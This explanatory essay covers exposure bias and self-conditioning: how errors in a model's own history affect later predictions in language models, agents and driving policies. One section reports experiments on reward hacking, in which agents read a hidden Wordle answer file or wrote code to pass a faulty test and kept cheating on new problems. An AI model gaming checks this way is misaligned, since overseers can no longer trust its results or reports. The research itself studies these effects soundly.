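Suppose a model's error over 100 tokens averages 0.4 per token on reference histories and 0.6 on histories it generated. Then $l\,e = 40$ and $R = 60$, so the excess is $20/40 = 50\%$. If the model did equally well on both kinds of history, the excess would be zero.

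Arora and colleagues applied this to the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters. The oracle was a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia. They gave the small model 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each and let it extend each one to a total of up to about 500 tokens. The table shows the excess error for different ways of choosing the next token, and the share of four-token runs that repeat earlier ones.

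| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p sampling (most probable tokens covering 94% of the probability) | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling (100 most probable tokens) | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

This partly answers Schmidt. Every row uses the same model, so the likelihood on held-out text is also the same, but the excess error ranges from 25% to 70%. Ordinary generalisation on real text therefore can't explain the differences between rows, though it might still explain why the model does worse on its own histories.

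The excess also grew almost in proportion to length, so the total regret grew nearly quadratically, as in the worst-case bound from imitation learning. With greedy decoding, however, total error after about 500 tokens was only 1.6 times the baseline, far below the worst case of about 500 times.

A decoding method can have less excess error without producing better text. At temperature 1.2, the model continued a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War with the arrest of General Grant at "the Battle of Camp Amish". Beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding but produced slightly less repetitive text.

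Because the measure is a ratio, it can also mislead researchers who compare different models. If better training lowers the baseline from 40 to 20 and the regret from 60 to 35, the total error falls by more than 40%, but the excess rises from 50% to 75%. The earlier draft by He and colleagues reports results on a similar ratio, EB-C, for ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. Its EB-C values were mostly below 1, meaning that it predicted better after its own prefixes than after real ones, but its text was still worse than that of an ordinary language model.

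### Why perplexity misses the effect

The first section's rules for alternating strings differ only after a slip, so perplexity, which measures a model's predictions only on real histories, can't distinguish between them.

In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with average error on reference histories, but at only 0.40 with regret per token. The first figure is nearly guaranteed, because the two quantities differ only by a constant that depends on the oracle. The second comes from comparing passages of different lengths, so it doesn't establish that improving a model's perplexity leaves its regret unchanged. A model that predicts real text better may well also do better when continuing its own text.

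### Can both results be right?

It is tempting to say that the two groups measured different things, with He and colleagues looking at the quality of text and Arora and colleagues at its divergence from a reference model. This is true of BLEU and the human ratings. A model could give a common word a probability of 0.2 where the oracle gives it 0.3, and no reader would notice. But EB-C is itself a divergence from a reference model. If we compute it with KL divergence and write $e_t$ for the baseline error at position $t$, the two measures are linked exactly:

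$$\text{excess}(l) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} e_t\,(\text{EB-C}_t - 1)}{\sum_{t=1}^{l} e_t}.$$

The excess error is thus a weighted average of how far EB-C lies above 1, so results reported in the two measures can be roughly compared. With plain sampling, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% over about 500 tokens. If the excess grew linearly and the baseline error was steady, EB-C would be about 1.16 at position 100. He and colleagues measured 1.009 there, also with plain sampling. Length therefore explains part of the difference between the headline results, but a large gap remains.

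One likely reason is the choice of divergence. He and colleagues used two measures that have a maximum value, which limits how much a single bad prediction can add to the average. KL divergence has no maximum, so a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the average.

The oracles also differ. He and colleagues trained their small model on text generated by its oracle, so the reference histories resembled its training data. Arora and colleagues used Wikipedia text to compare GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, with an oracle specialized for Wikipedia. Neither kind of history in that comparison matches GPT-2's training data, so some of the excess may reflect a change of subject or style instead of the model's errors. Their oracle is also a GPT-2 model, and it may predict badly when its input contains a loop. If it assigns high probability to the loop continuing,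 as the small model does, the measured error will be too low.

Exposure bias probably did little harm to these models when they sampled a hundred or so words, and more when they generated longer passages or used greedy decoding. Even then it added tens of percent to the error, far less than the worst case. Neither study tests whether false statements lead to more false statements, which matters more for current models than whether a 20-word passage resembles Wikipedia text.

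### Distilled models in 2026

Recent measurements of excess error come mostly from distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher is a convenient oracle because it can compute probabilities after any history, including the student's own, and because matching it is the goal of distillation.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, distilled models that answer questions about images. With standard distillation, the excess error rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%, whereas Arora and colleagues found a steady rise. A constant excess of 30% means that $R(l)$ is about $1.3\,l\,e(l)$, so total error grows in proportion to length, as it does in the two-state chain once recoveries balance new errors. The image may help, because the student can still condition on it even when its answer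 began badly.

Chen and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's predictions for the token right after one the student had sampled. This kept the excess between −10% and 10%. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 64.3 to 66.4.

The extra training probably raised the student's scores in some more general way than by lowering exposure bias, as one would expect from Schmidt's argument. The largest gain, from 57.9 to 63.0, came on a multiple-choice test, where an answer can be a single letter and errors have little room to accumulate.

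Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, trained students to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. These students had lower excess error than students from standard distillation, even though they trained only on fixed text, never on their own output. Better learning from correct histories can evidently reduce exposure bias, so a method can lower it without teaching models to recover from their errors.

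### Models that fill in blanks

A similar mismatch exists in masked diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. They start with blanks and fill in some at each step, usually the ones they are most confident about. During training, developers hide part of a real text and have the model guess the missing words in one go, so every visible word is correct. In use, most of the visible words are the model's own earlier guesses. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of standard training.

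A simple way to measure the mismatch is to compare two losses at the same share of blanks. The static loss is measured by hiding, say, half the words of a real text and having the model predict them. For the sequential loss, the model starts from all blanks and fills in half of them itself before predicting the rest. If the static loss is 2.0 and the sequential loss is 2.5, the ratio of sequential to static loss is 1.25.

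Even a perfect model can have a ratio far above 1, for the same reason as in the chatbot example. Suppose the model has learned the alternating strings perfectly and the original text is ABABABAB. Half the time, it will write B first, which correctly begins the other string, BABABABA. If the sequential loss then uses the original text as its target, the model gives the remaining letters of that text a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. Comparing the model's predictions with those of an oracle that reads the same partly filled text would avoid this problem.

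Pei and colleagues changed the training so that the model fills in the same text in two successive stages and stores what it learns in temporary weights. On BABILong, which tests whether a model can find and use facts in a long text, one model's score at 8,000 tokens rose from 47.4% to 55.0%, even without the temporary weights at run time. But they created both stages by hiding words of a real text, so the model never trained on its own wrong guesses. The gain therefore doesn't measure exposure bias, and may come from the added memory or the richer training signal.

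### Audio tokens

Exposure bias may be unusually mild in text. He and colleagues note that their results don't rule out a larger effect in other applications. Audio is a likely candidate. Many speech and music generators convert sound into tokens and predict them one at a time, as a language model does with words. At 50 tokens a second, half a minute of speech takes 1,500 tokens, while its transcript takes about 100, so small errors have many more steps in which to build up.

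Text generators are also trained to some extent on continuing after an error, because their training data include people's typos and corrections. Clean recordings contain nothing like the faint buzz that an audio generator might introduce by choosing slightly wrong tokens. The generator could easily continue the buzz as if it were part of the recording, much as a video model preserves a colour tint. Audio quality could therefore drop clearly even if text quality barely drops.

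The prefix experiment would be a good test of this. Researchers could give a speech model ten seconds of either real audio or its own output, then score the next few seconds it generates. If both prefixes ended at the same word, the test would also help separate exposure bias from the attention errors that make speech systems lose their place in the text.

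## Do current language models err more after seeing their own errors?

The prefix experiments scored style and word probabilities, so they could not show whether one wrong answer leads to another. The running-sum task mentioned earlier tests this better because every answer is a number that is either right or wrong.

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a table of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result, without writing out any working. The table stayed in the context and the instructions explained the procedure, so the task did not test knowledge or planning.

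All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Qwen3-32B was the best of the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters, yet its chance of getting every turn right dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most of the difficulty came from keeping a running total while doing both.

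A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong. The measure therefore captures only new errors, unlike the cascades in data analysis, where one bad table makes every later answer wrong. Strictly applied, it would also penalise a model for correcting its total, but models that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps could rarely have done this. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, failed without those steps when they had to process more than six words in one turn.

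### Separating errors from length

Accuracy might fall because long contexts are hard to use, whatever they contain, or because the context fills with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Everything else about the histories, including their format and number of turns, stayed the same.

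Let $A_t(q)$ be the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $q$ of the earlier answers is wrong. The total decline since the first turn then splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - A_{100}(q) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(q)}_{\text{errors}}.$$

Suppose a model is 99% accurate at the start, and at turn 100 it is 90% accurate if all its earlier answers were correct but 60% accurate if half were wrong. The length of the history then lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points, and the errors in it lower accuracy by a further 30.

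Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, and that it fell further as they raised the share of errors in the history. They call this further drop self-conditioning.

How much this matters in an ordinary run depends on how steeply the error rate responds to past errors. As a rough model, suppose the error rate is $e_0 + kf$, where $f$ is the share of earlier answers that were wrong. In the long run $f$ must equal the error rate it produces, so it settles at

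$$f = \frac{e_0}{1-k}.$$

With $e_0 = 2\%$ and $k = 0.5$, the error rate levels off at 4% and is nearly there by turn 100. With $k = 0.9$ it eventually levels off at 20% but reaches only about 9% by turn 100, so a 100-turn test would show the error rate rising steadily with no sign of levelling off. Researchers can measure $k$ directly by rewriting the history, without waiting for the model to make enough mistakes of its own.

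The model did not make the planted errors, although they appeared in its turns. Sinha and colleagues did not also present the same errors as someone else's work, so the experiment can't show that authorship matters. They suggest that self-conditioning is closely related to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its context. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and its most likely continuation may well be another wrong total.

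### Larger models

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 rose steadily with model size. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, were nearly perfect, so a hundred turns of context did little to reduce their accuracy.

Planted errors still lowered the larger models' accuracy. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with size, which would make sense if larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains. But a model that starts near 100% accuracy can also lose more of it than one that starts low, so a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean greater sensitivity to errors. It is safer to conclude that scaling up removed most of the loss from length, at the lengths tested, but not the loss from errors.

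Sinha and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in more realistic tasks by reading failed agent runs that another group had collected and annotated. They looked for failures annotated as stemming from the agent's earlier mistakes, such as a plan that had become illogical or a misjudgement of its progress. They estimated that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) resembled self-conditioning, along with 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require research and tools). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

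These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results. Nobody altered the agents' histories, and the sample leaves out runs that succeeded despite mistakes. An agent can also keep failing because it is still stuck in the same place, like the walker that kept jumping back to its starting point.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

With their reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had been trained to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

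Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models less to continue the context and more to get the task right. Or the reason may be the chat format, which deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns and leaves only the answers, so the model works out each new turn more or less afresh. Given room to reason, it could look up all the words in the table again and recompute the total, and its earlier totals would not affect the answer.

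The experiment can't separate these explanations because the Qwen3 models had both advantages. In a separate test, Gemma3 models wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to, and they had neither advantage.

| | Earlier reasoning kept in the context | Earlier reasoning deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason | No test | Qwen3: no self-conditioning |
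| Model reasons because the prompt says so | Gemma3: self-conditioning | The model stopped reasoning |

Sinha and colleagues found no references to earlier answers in the Qwen3 models' reasoning. This fits the idea that the models treat each turn independently, but reinforcement learning could have taught them to do so. It would help a lot to run the missing test, in which the models' earlier reasoning, with planted errors, stays in the context. If the models then began to self-condition, deleting that reasoning was probably what had protected them.

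Asking models to check their earlier work did not reliably help. Accuracy improved at first for the Gemma3 models, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Newer tests

The closest follow-up to the Qwen3 result doesn't show whether that result holds for newer reasoning models, because it used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the model process a ledger for up to 400 steps. At each step, the model had to write a running count of the records, add two numbers, copy a code and flag any code that had appeared before.

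Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the count in one of the model's lines to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

This shows how strongly a value in its history can influence a model, but Sinha and colleagues measured a different effect. A model that writes 111 after a false 110 carries the earlier error forward without making a new one. It has added 1 correctly, so the running-sum scoring would count that step as right.

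The ledger results also suggest that earlier errors don't cause every late failure. Mistakes in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it. When Serval counted only steps without any earlier error in the history, the rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385. Those numbers are small, but a second machine gave almost the same result. Part of the increase came from codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which can only happen late in a run.

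Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of test on stronger reasoning models in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models a problem together with one or two wrong attempts at it, and told them to check the attempts before writing a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each problem.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
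| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

The strongest models' scores fell little, and in another competition GPT-5 did very slightly better with one wrong attempt than with none. Gemini 3 Pro also scored close to the maximum, where these problems can't show much. The weaker models' scores fell a lot, and the drop remained substantial on most benchmarks when the prompt explicitly labeled the attempt as wrong.

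To see what the models were taking from the wrong attempts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted how many changes turn one tree into another. Solutions written with a wrong attempt in the context were closer to that attempt than solutions written without it, so the models were reusing part of its structure even when they didn't copy the answer.

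Most of the attempts came from other models, so this too is only indirect evidence about a model's own errors. In another test, however, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly received its own previous solution and tried to improve it. Its accuracy gradually fell, while taking a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy.

Reasoning models can therefore still be affected by errors in their context. This is consistent with the Qwen3 result because a reasoning model can ignore its old totals in the running sum, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine the wrong attempt, so its ideas were bound to enter the new reasoning.

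### Repeating an answer and making new mistakes

After an error, a model may repeat the same wrong answer or become less accurate on something new, and these two effects are easy to confuse. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied repetition in *Pigeonholing*. They asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as its reply, and asked the same question again. In some tests, they inserted several such rounds before asking the final time. The user never said that the answer was wrong.

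On problems about shapes in space, a wrong earlier reply lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Gemini lost accuracy even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. In tests of three small open models, repeated wrong replies lowered accuracy more than a single one did. Averaged over six benchmarks, one wrong reply cut accuracy by 10–42%, depending on the model, and five cut it by 24–62%.

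Much of this was copying. On a set of difficult four-option science questions, Nam and colleagues picked the inserted error at random from the three wrong options. If a model's later mistakes were unrelated to the inserted error, about a third of them would match it. Across seven open models, 45–87% matched after two wrong replies and 75–99% after ten.

In ordinary use, someone who asks the same question six times is usually unhappy with the answer. A person would probably realize this, but the models became more certain. Conversations with ten identical wrong replies are rare, though, so the figures for one or two such replies are a better guide to everyday use.

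An answer can also influence a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models on pairs such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". He fixed the model's first answer as Yes or No and measured how far this moved the second. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds of answering Yes to the second question, the shift is

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(\text{first answer No}).$$

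For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 after a Yes and 1 to 1 after a No, then $\kappa = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The two conversations differ by a single token, so that token must cause the shift.

Armstrong traced most of the effect to one direction in each model's internal activity, shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it. The influence sometimes worked against consistency. In three instruction-tuned models, moving the internal state towards a first answer of Yes made Yes less likely for 14–49% of second questions, compared with 0–21% in the versions without that tuning.

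Some influence between related questions is sensible. For example, someone who has said that chess is a sport has taken a broad view of sport, and should probably keep to it. The experiment shows one way a wrong answer could affect answers to other questions, but doesn't measure how often it makes those answers wrong. Armstrong also switched off reasoning in the hybrid Qwen3 models, so the results provide little evidence about how reasoning would change the effect.

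### Recovery within one response

Reasoning gives a model a chance to correct a mistake before it answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by taking correct answers with written reasoning, changing one step to make it wrong, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. By the paper's corrected count, the model fixed the error in 27% of cases. In another 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and in 28% the error led to a wrong answer.

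So the final answer stayed correct about 72% of the time. The model may not have recovered in all those cases, since some written steps have little effect on the answer. The proportions also depend on how the researchers sorted the responses. Under a simpler set of rules, 43% of answers counted as wrong.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares models trained to reason with ordinary chat models. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, the reasoning models recovered from failures in their own working two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, which depends more on recognising patterns, the chat models recovered more often and scored higher. The failures arose naturally rather than being planted, so the two kinds of model may have made mistakes of different severity. Still, the comparison suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on having something to check step by step. A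 running sum is about as easy to check as any task, so it is a favourable case for reasoning models.

### Wrong turns in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated users who revealed a request one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the whole request came in one message. The models lost some ability, but most of the drop came from much greater variation between attempts.

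Models often answered before they had the information they needed, and then failed to recover when they received the rest. Suppose a user asks for a program that ranks students by score, and only later mentions that tied students should share a rank. A model that has already written a program may patch it when starting again would be better, and the patched program may still rely on an assumption that no longer holds.

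Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than simply to unreliable models. Their method for closing this gap recovered much of the lost performance, which is good evidence that misunderstanding is involved but doesn't rule out self-conditioning. A model that understands the request from the start never writes the wrong early answer, so the same fix would remove both causes.

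The two explanations could easily be parts of one process, in which a misunderstanding produces the first bad answer and that answer then makes the misunderstanding harder to correct. Testing this would require keeping the user's messages fixed and changing only the model's earlier replies, as in the running-sum experiment. The 39% figure comes from comparing two quite different conversations, so it doesn't measure how much a model's own errors reduce its performance.

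A later study, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), tries to find the turn where a conversation went wrong. It draws on earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once told where it is. Models may therefore fail to correct many mistakes because they don't notice them.

### The self-correction blind spot

Whether a model notices an error may also depend on who made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to correct an error in its own output when it does correct the same error from a user. Missing knowledge can't explain this failure, since the error is the same in both cases. Likewise, GPT-4 could reject most of the false claims in its snowballing hallucinations when asked about them separately.

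The difference in roles could plausibly explain this blind spot. Pointing out a mistake is a common way to respond to a user's message, but a model continues its own unfinished sentence, and in most written text, what follows a statement assumes it is true. If this is right, the blind spot is a learned tendency that training could change.

But a model's own earlier replies don't always influence it more than a user's words do. When Nam and colleagues put wrong solutions to programming problems in the context, accuracy fell by 45% if the user had suggested them and by 36% if they appeared as the model's own replies over five turns. On controversial opinions, the model's own replies had the larger effect. Models abandoned their usual position 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and 18% when it came from the user. Failing to detect an error is a different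 problem from adopting one, and the source of the error may affect the two differently.

### Does earlier misconduct lead to more?

If a model's history can make it less accurate, it might also make it less honest. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in the context. A file hidden elsewhere on the system contained the answer. They ran each model 20 times. The models often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it again, a pattern of hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

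The evidence doesn't fully support that word, because opening the file once also gives the model its location. Suppose that in half of the runs the model finds the file at once and reads it in 90% of games, and in the other half it never finds it. The overall rate is then 45% and the rate after a first hack is 90%, even if having read the file has no effect on how likely a model with its location is to read it again. It is also unclear whether every case was misconduct, since the benchmark's standard Wordle instructions didn't forbid opening other files.

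Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by planting the misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time.

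In one experiment, Vaid showed agents a cheating program that the system had accepted. Cheating rose sharply when the program appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, with 72 of 84 agents cheating, and rose even more when it appeared as a teammate's work, with all 84 cheating. The program also showed the agents how to pass the faulty test, and the word "accepted" suggested that cheating was allowed. In other experiments, a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without seeing an example.

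Repeating a cheat on the same problem is much like repeating a wrong answer. Vaid tested whether cheating carries over to new work by giving agents a second problem with no examples attached. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat on the first problem, in the same conversation, cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no examples. Nearly all agents that see an accepted cheat copy it, so most of these conversations probably contained the agent's own cheating as well as the teammate's, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

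When a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The carryover came mostly from the full conversation and wasn't passed on through written notes.

Models also differ widely in how they respond to such a history. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. To isolate the effect of a model's own misconduct, researchers would have to plant a cheat in its history with no teammate and no sign of approval, then give it a new problem that needs a different trick. Neither Vaid nor Roth and colleagues ran that experiment.

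## What does dropping history during training fix?

If a model relies too heavily on its history, one remedy is to take the history away for part of its training. In history dropout, each training example loses its history with probability $q$ and gets a blank in its place, while the target stays the same. Let $x$ be the current input, such as a camera frame, $h$ the history, $\varnothing$ the blank, and $\ell$ the error in predicting the next action. Training then minimises

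$$L_q = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, h)\right] + q\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, \varnothing)\right].$$

Take the earlier driving example, in which ordinary training favours copying because it is wrong in 1% of recorded frames and a rule that reads the road is wrong in 3%. With a blank history there is nothing to copy. If the choice is between braking and accelerating and the two are equally common, a copying policy must then guess, and it is wrong half the time. At $q = 0.5$ its average error is

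$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 25.5\%,$$

while the rule that reads the road still errs in 3% of frames and now wins easily.

A much smaller $q$ would be enough in this example. Copying has an error rate of $1\% + 49\%\,q$, which exceeds the 3% error rate of reading the road once $q$ is above about 4%. But the threshold depends on how easy the action is to guess. If the driver brakes in only 5% of frames, a policy that always guesses "accelerate" is wrong only 5% of the time, and $q$ has to exceed 50% before reading the road has the lower error rate.

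### Why a network can go on copying

The example leaves out a policy that copies when it has a history and looks at the road when it doesn't. At $q = 0.5$, its average error is 2%, lower than that of either rule alone. But the history is always available at run time, so this policy always copies and stays stopped at the green light.

The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A blank history is distinguishable from a complete one, so a network can minimise the two terms of $L_q$ separately, and the best predictor for complete histories is the same at every $q$ below 1. Given enough capacity and training, history dropout would not change how a model uses a complete history.

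Real networks have limited capacity, and they use the same internal features for both kinds of example. Without dropout, learning what a traffic light looks like reduces the training loss only on the 1% of frames where copying fails. At $q = 0.5$ copying fails about 25 times as often, so learning this can reduce the loss far more. Once the network can recognise a green light, it can also use that ability when it has a history, to correct the 1% of frames that copying gets wrong, but whether it does so has to be tested.

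Developers can also leave dropout on at run time. Suppose the policy that learned both rules drives with a blank history in a random half of the frames. Each time the history is blank, the policy chooses an action by reading the road, then repeats that action until the next blank. A choice lasts two frames on average, so at ten frames a second the car moves off a fraction of a second after the light changes. The policy misreads the road 3% of the time, the same rate as the rule that reads the road, and each error also lasts about two frames.

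### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used history dropout in a driving system at Waymo, the self-driving car company. They trained it on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. The network takes in overhead images showing lanes, traffic lights, other vehicles and the intended route. One image shows the car's positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. From all these images, the network predicts where the car should go in the next two seconds.

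Bansal and colleagues worried that the network would "cheat" by extending the trail. A human driver slows down before a stop sign, so the recorded trail already shows the car slowing. A network could learn to stop only when the trail shows this slowing, and would then never stop for a sign when driving by itself. To prevent this, they removed the trail from 50% of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position.

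This form of dropout may work especially well for a waiting car. After eight seconds at a red light, all the dots in the trail overlap, so the image looks much like one with the trail removed. In training, such images usually came from moving cars, because Bansal and colleagues had also discarded recordings of long stops. The training data therefore gives the network little evidence that a single dot means the car should stay still.

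All five models in the comparison were trained with the trail missing from half of the examples. One test placed the car off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend, in 20 variations, and checked whether it got back to its lane.

| Model | Training | Recovered, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M0 | Imitation with history dropout | 0 |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed paths | At least the slower half |
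| M2 | M1 plus penalties for collisions and leaving the road | At least the slower half |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | 20 |
| M4 | M2 with imitation switched off in a random half of the examples | 20 |

To make a perturbed path, Bansal and colleagues shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the recorded one. M2 also added losses for following the shape of the recorded path and for predicting the road and other vehicles.

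M0's failure is not surprising, because the test measured how the models handled unfamiliar situations. Hiding past positions during training makes a network rely on them less, but it adds no examples of a car pointing the wrong way.

In another test, a parked car blocked part of the road. Every model except M4 hit it in about half of the 20 variations, and M0 sometimes got stuck behind it. M4 hit it in 10% of them, and some of those variations may have left too little time to steer around it. When a slower car was ahead, though, M4 twice tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road, and M3 did better in the variations with the biggest difference in speed.

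All five models did well on simple tasks, including 20 scenarios with stop signs and 20 with red lights. M4 also behaved correctly in 20 scenarios with the stop sign present and 20 with it removed, so it was responding to the sign. This is consistent with dropout having prevented the shortcut, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained without dropout would have driven past the signs. The stop-sign story is a good reason to try history dropout, though these experiments don't show how much it helped.

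The study clearly shows why such comparisons need closed-loop tests, in which the model's outputs determine what it sees next. Open-loop tests instead score predictions made from recorded histories. On 10,000 recorded examples, M0 made smaller errors than M4, although M4 drove far better and later controlled a real car.

### Dropout against copying

Wen and colleagues ran the missing comparison in both their studies of the copycat problem by also training policies with dropout on the history. The table shows rewards for simulated robots and the share of trips completed in the CARLA driving simulator.

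| Task | No history | History | History with dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, joint positions | 1300 | 1750 | 830 |
| HalfCheetah, joint positions | −38 | 820 | 406 |
| Hopper, joint positions | 275 | 293 | 223 |
| Humanoid, joint positions | 587 | 565 | 577 |
| Reacher, joint positions | −79 | −64 | −80 |
| Walker2d, joint positions | 363 | 592 | 283 |
| HalfCheetah, images | 4 | 615 | 96 |
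| Hopper, images | 601 | 740 | 617 |
| Walker2d, images | 481 | 614 | 594 |
| CARLA | 42.7% | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| CARLA without a speed reading | 9.2% | 25.7% | 25.3% |

Dropout did worse than plain history in nine of the eleven rows. The two gains, for Humanoid and for CARLA with a speed reading, are well within the variation between training runs. In CARLA, where extra frames do the most harm, dropout recovered about one of the ten percentage points lost by adding history.

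These results count against history dropout as a general cure for copying, but they don't show that ChauffeurNet's version failed. Bansal and colleagues removed the whole trail at once, while Wen and colleagues applied standard dropout, which blanks individual values at random, to the past observations. A network can often still work out the previous action from the joint positions or pixels that remain. In the 2020 study, Wen and colleagues suggested that dropout suits cases where the misleading information is in a single input, and that in their tasks it was spread over many. They may also have put less effort into tuning dropout because they were comparing it with their own methods.

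Limiting the information that passes through the network worked better than blanking it at random. One method in the 2020 study adds noise to the network's internal features and penalizes the information they carry, so that only the most useful information remains. Used alone, this method earned a higher reward than plain history in five of the six tasks with joint positions, and raised the reward on Walker2d from 592 to 962.

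The 2021 study by Wen and colleagues left the history complete but gave more weight to training frames in which the expert's past actions predict the next one badly. If copying fails in 1% of frames and those frames count ten times as much as the others, its weighted error rises from 1% to about 9%. Training can then favor a rule that reads the road with a 3% error, without blanking out any history. The policy completed 43.4% of CARLA trips when it had a speed reading, which was no better than having no history. It completed 36.8% without the speed reading, which was much better than either plain history or dropout. When the weights were too large, some policies couldn't stay in their lane.

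### Hiding the car's own speed

Better evidence for dropout comes from a study of driving planners, which work from maps and tracked objects instead of camera images. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving in four cities. They varied what a planner knew about its own car and scored it out of 100 in both kinds of test.

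| What the planner knows about its car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Current position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| Also speed, acceleration and steering | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| The same, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 |

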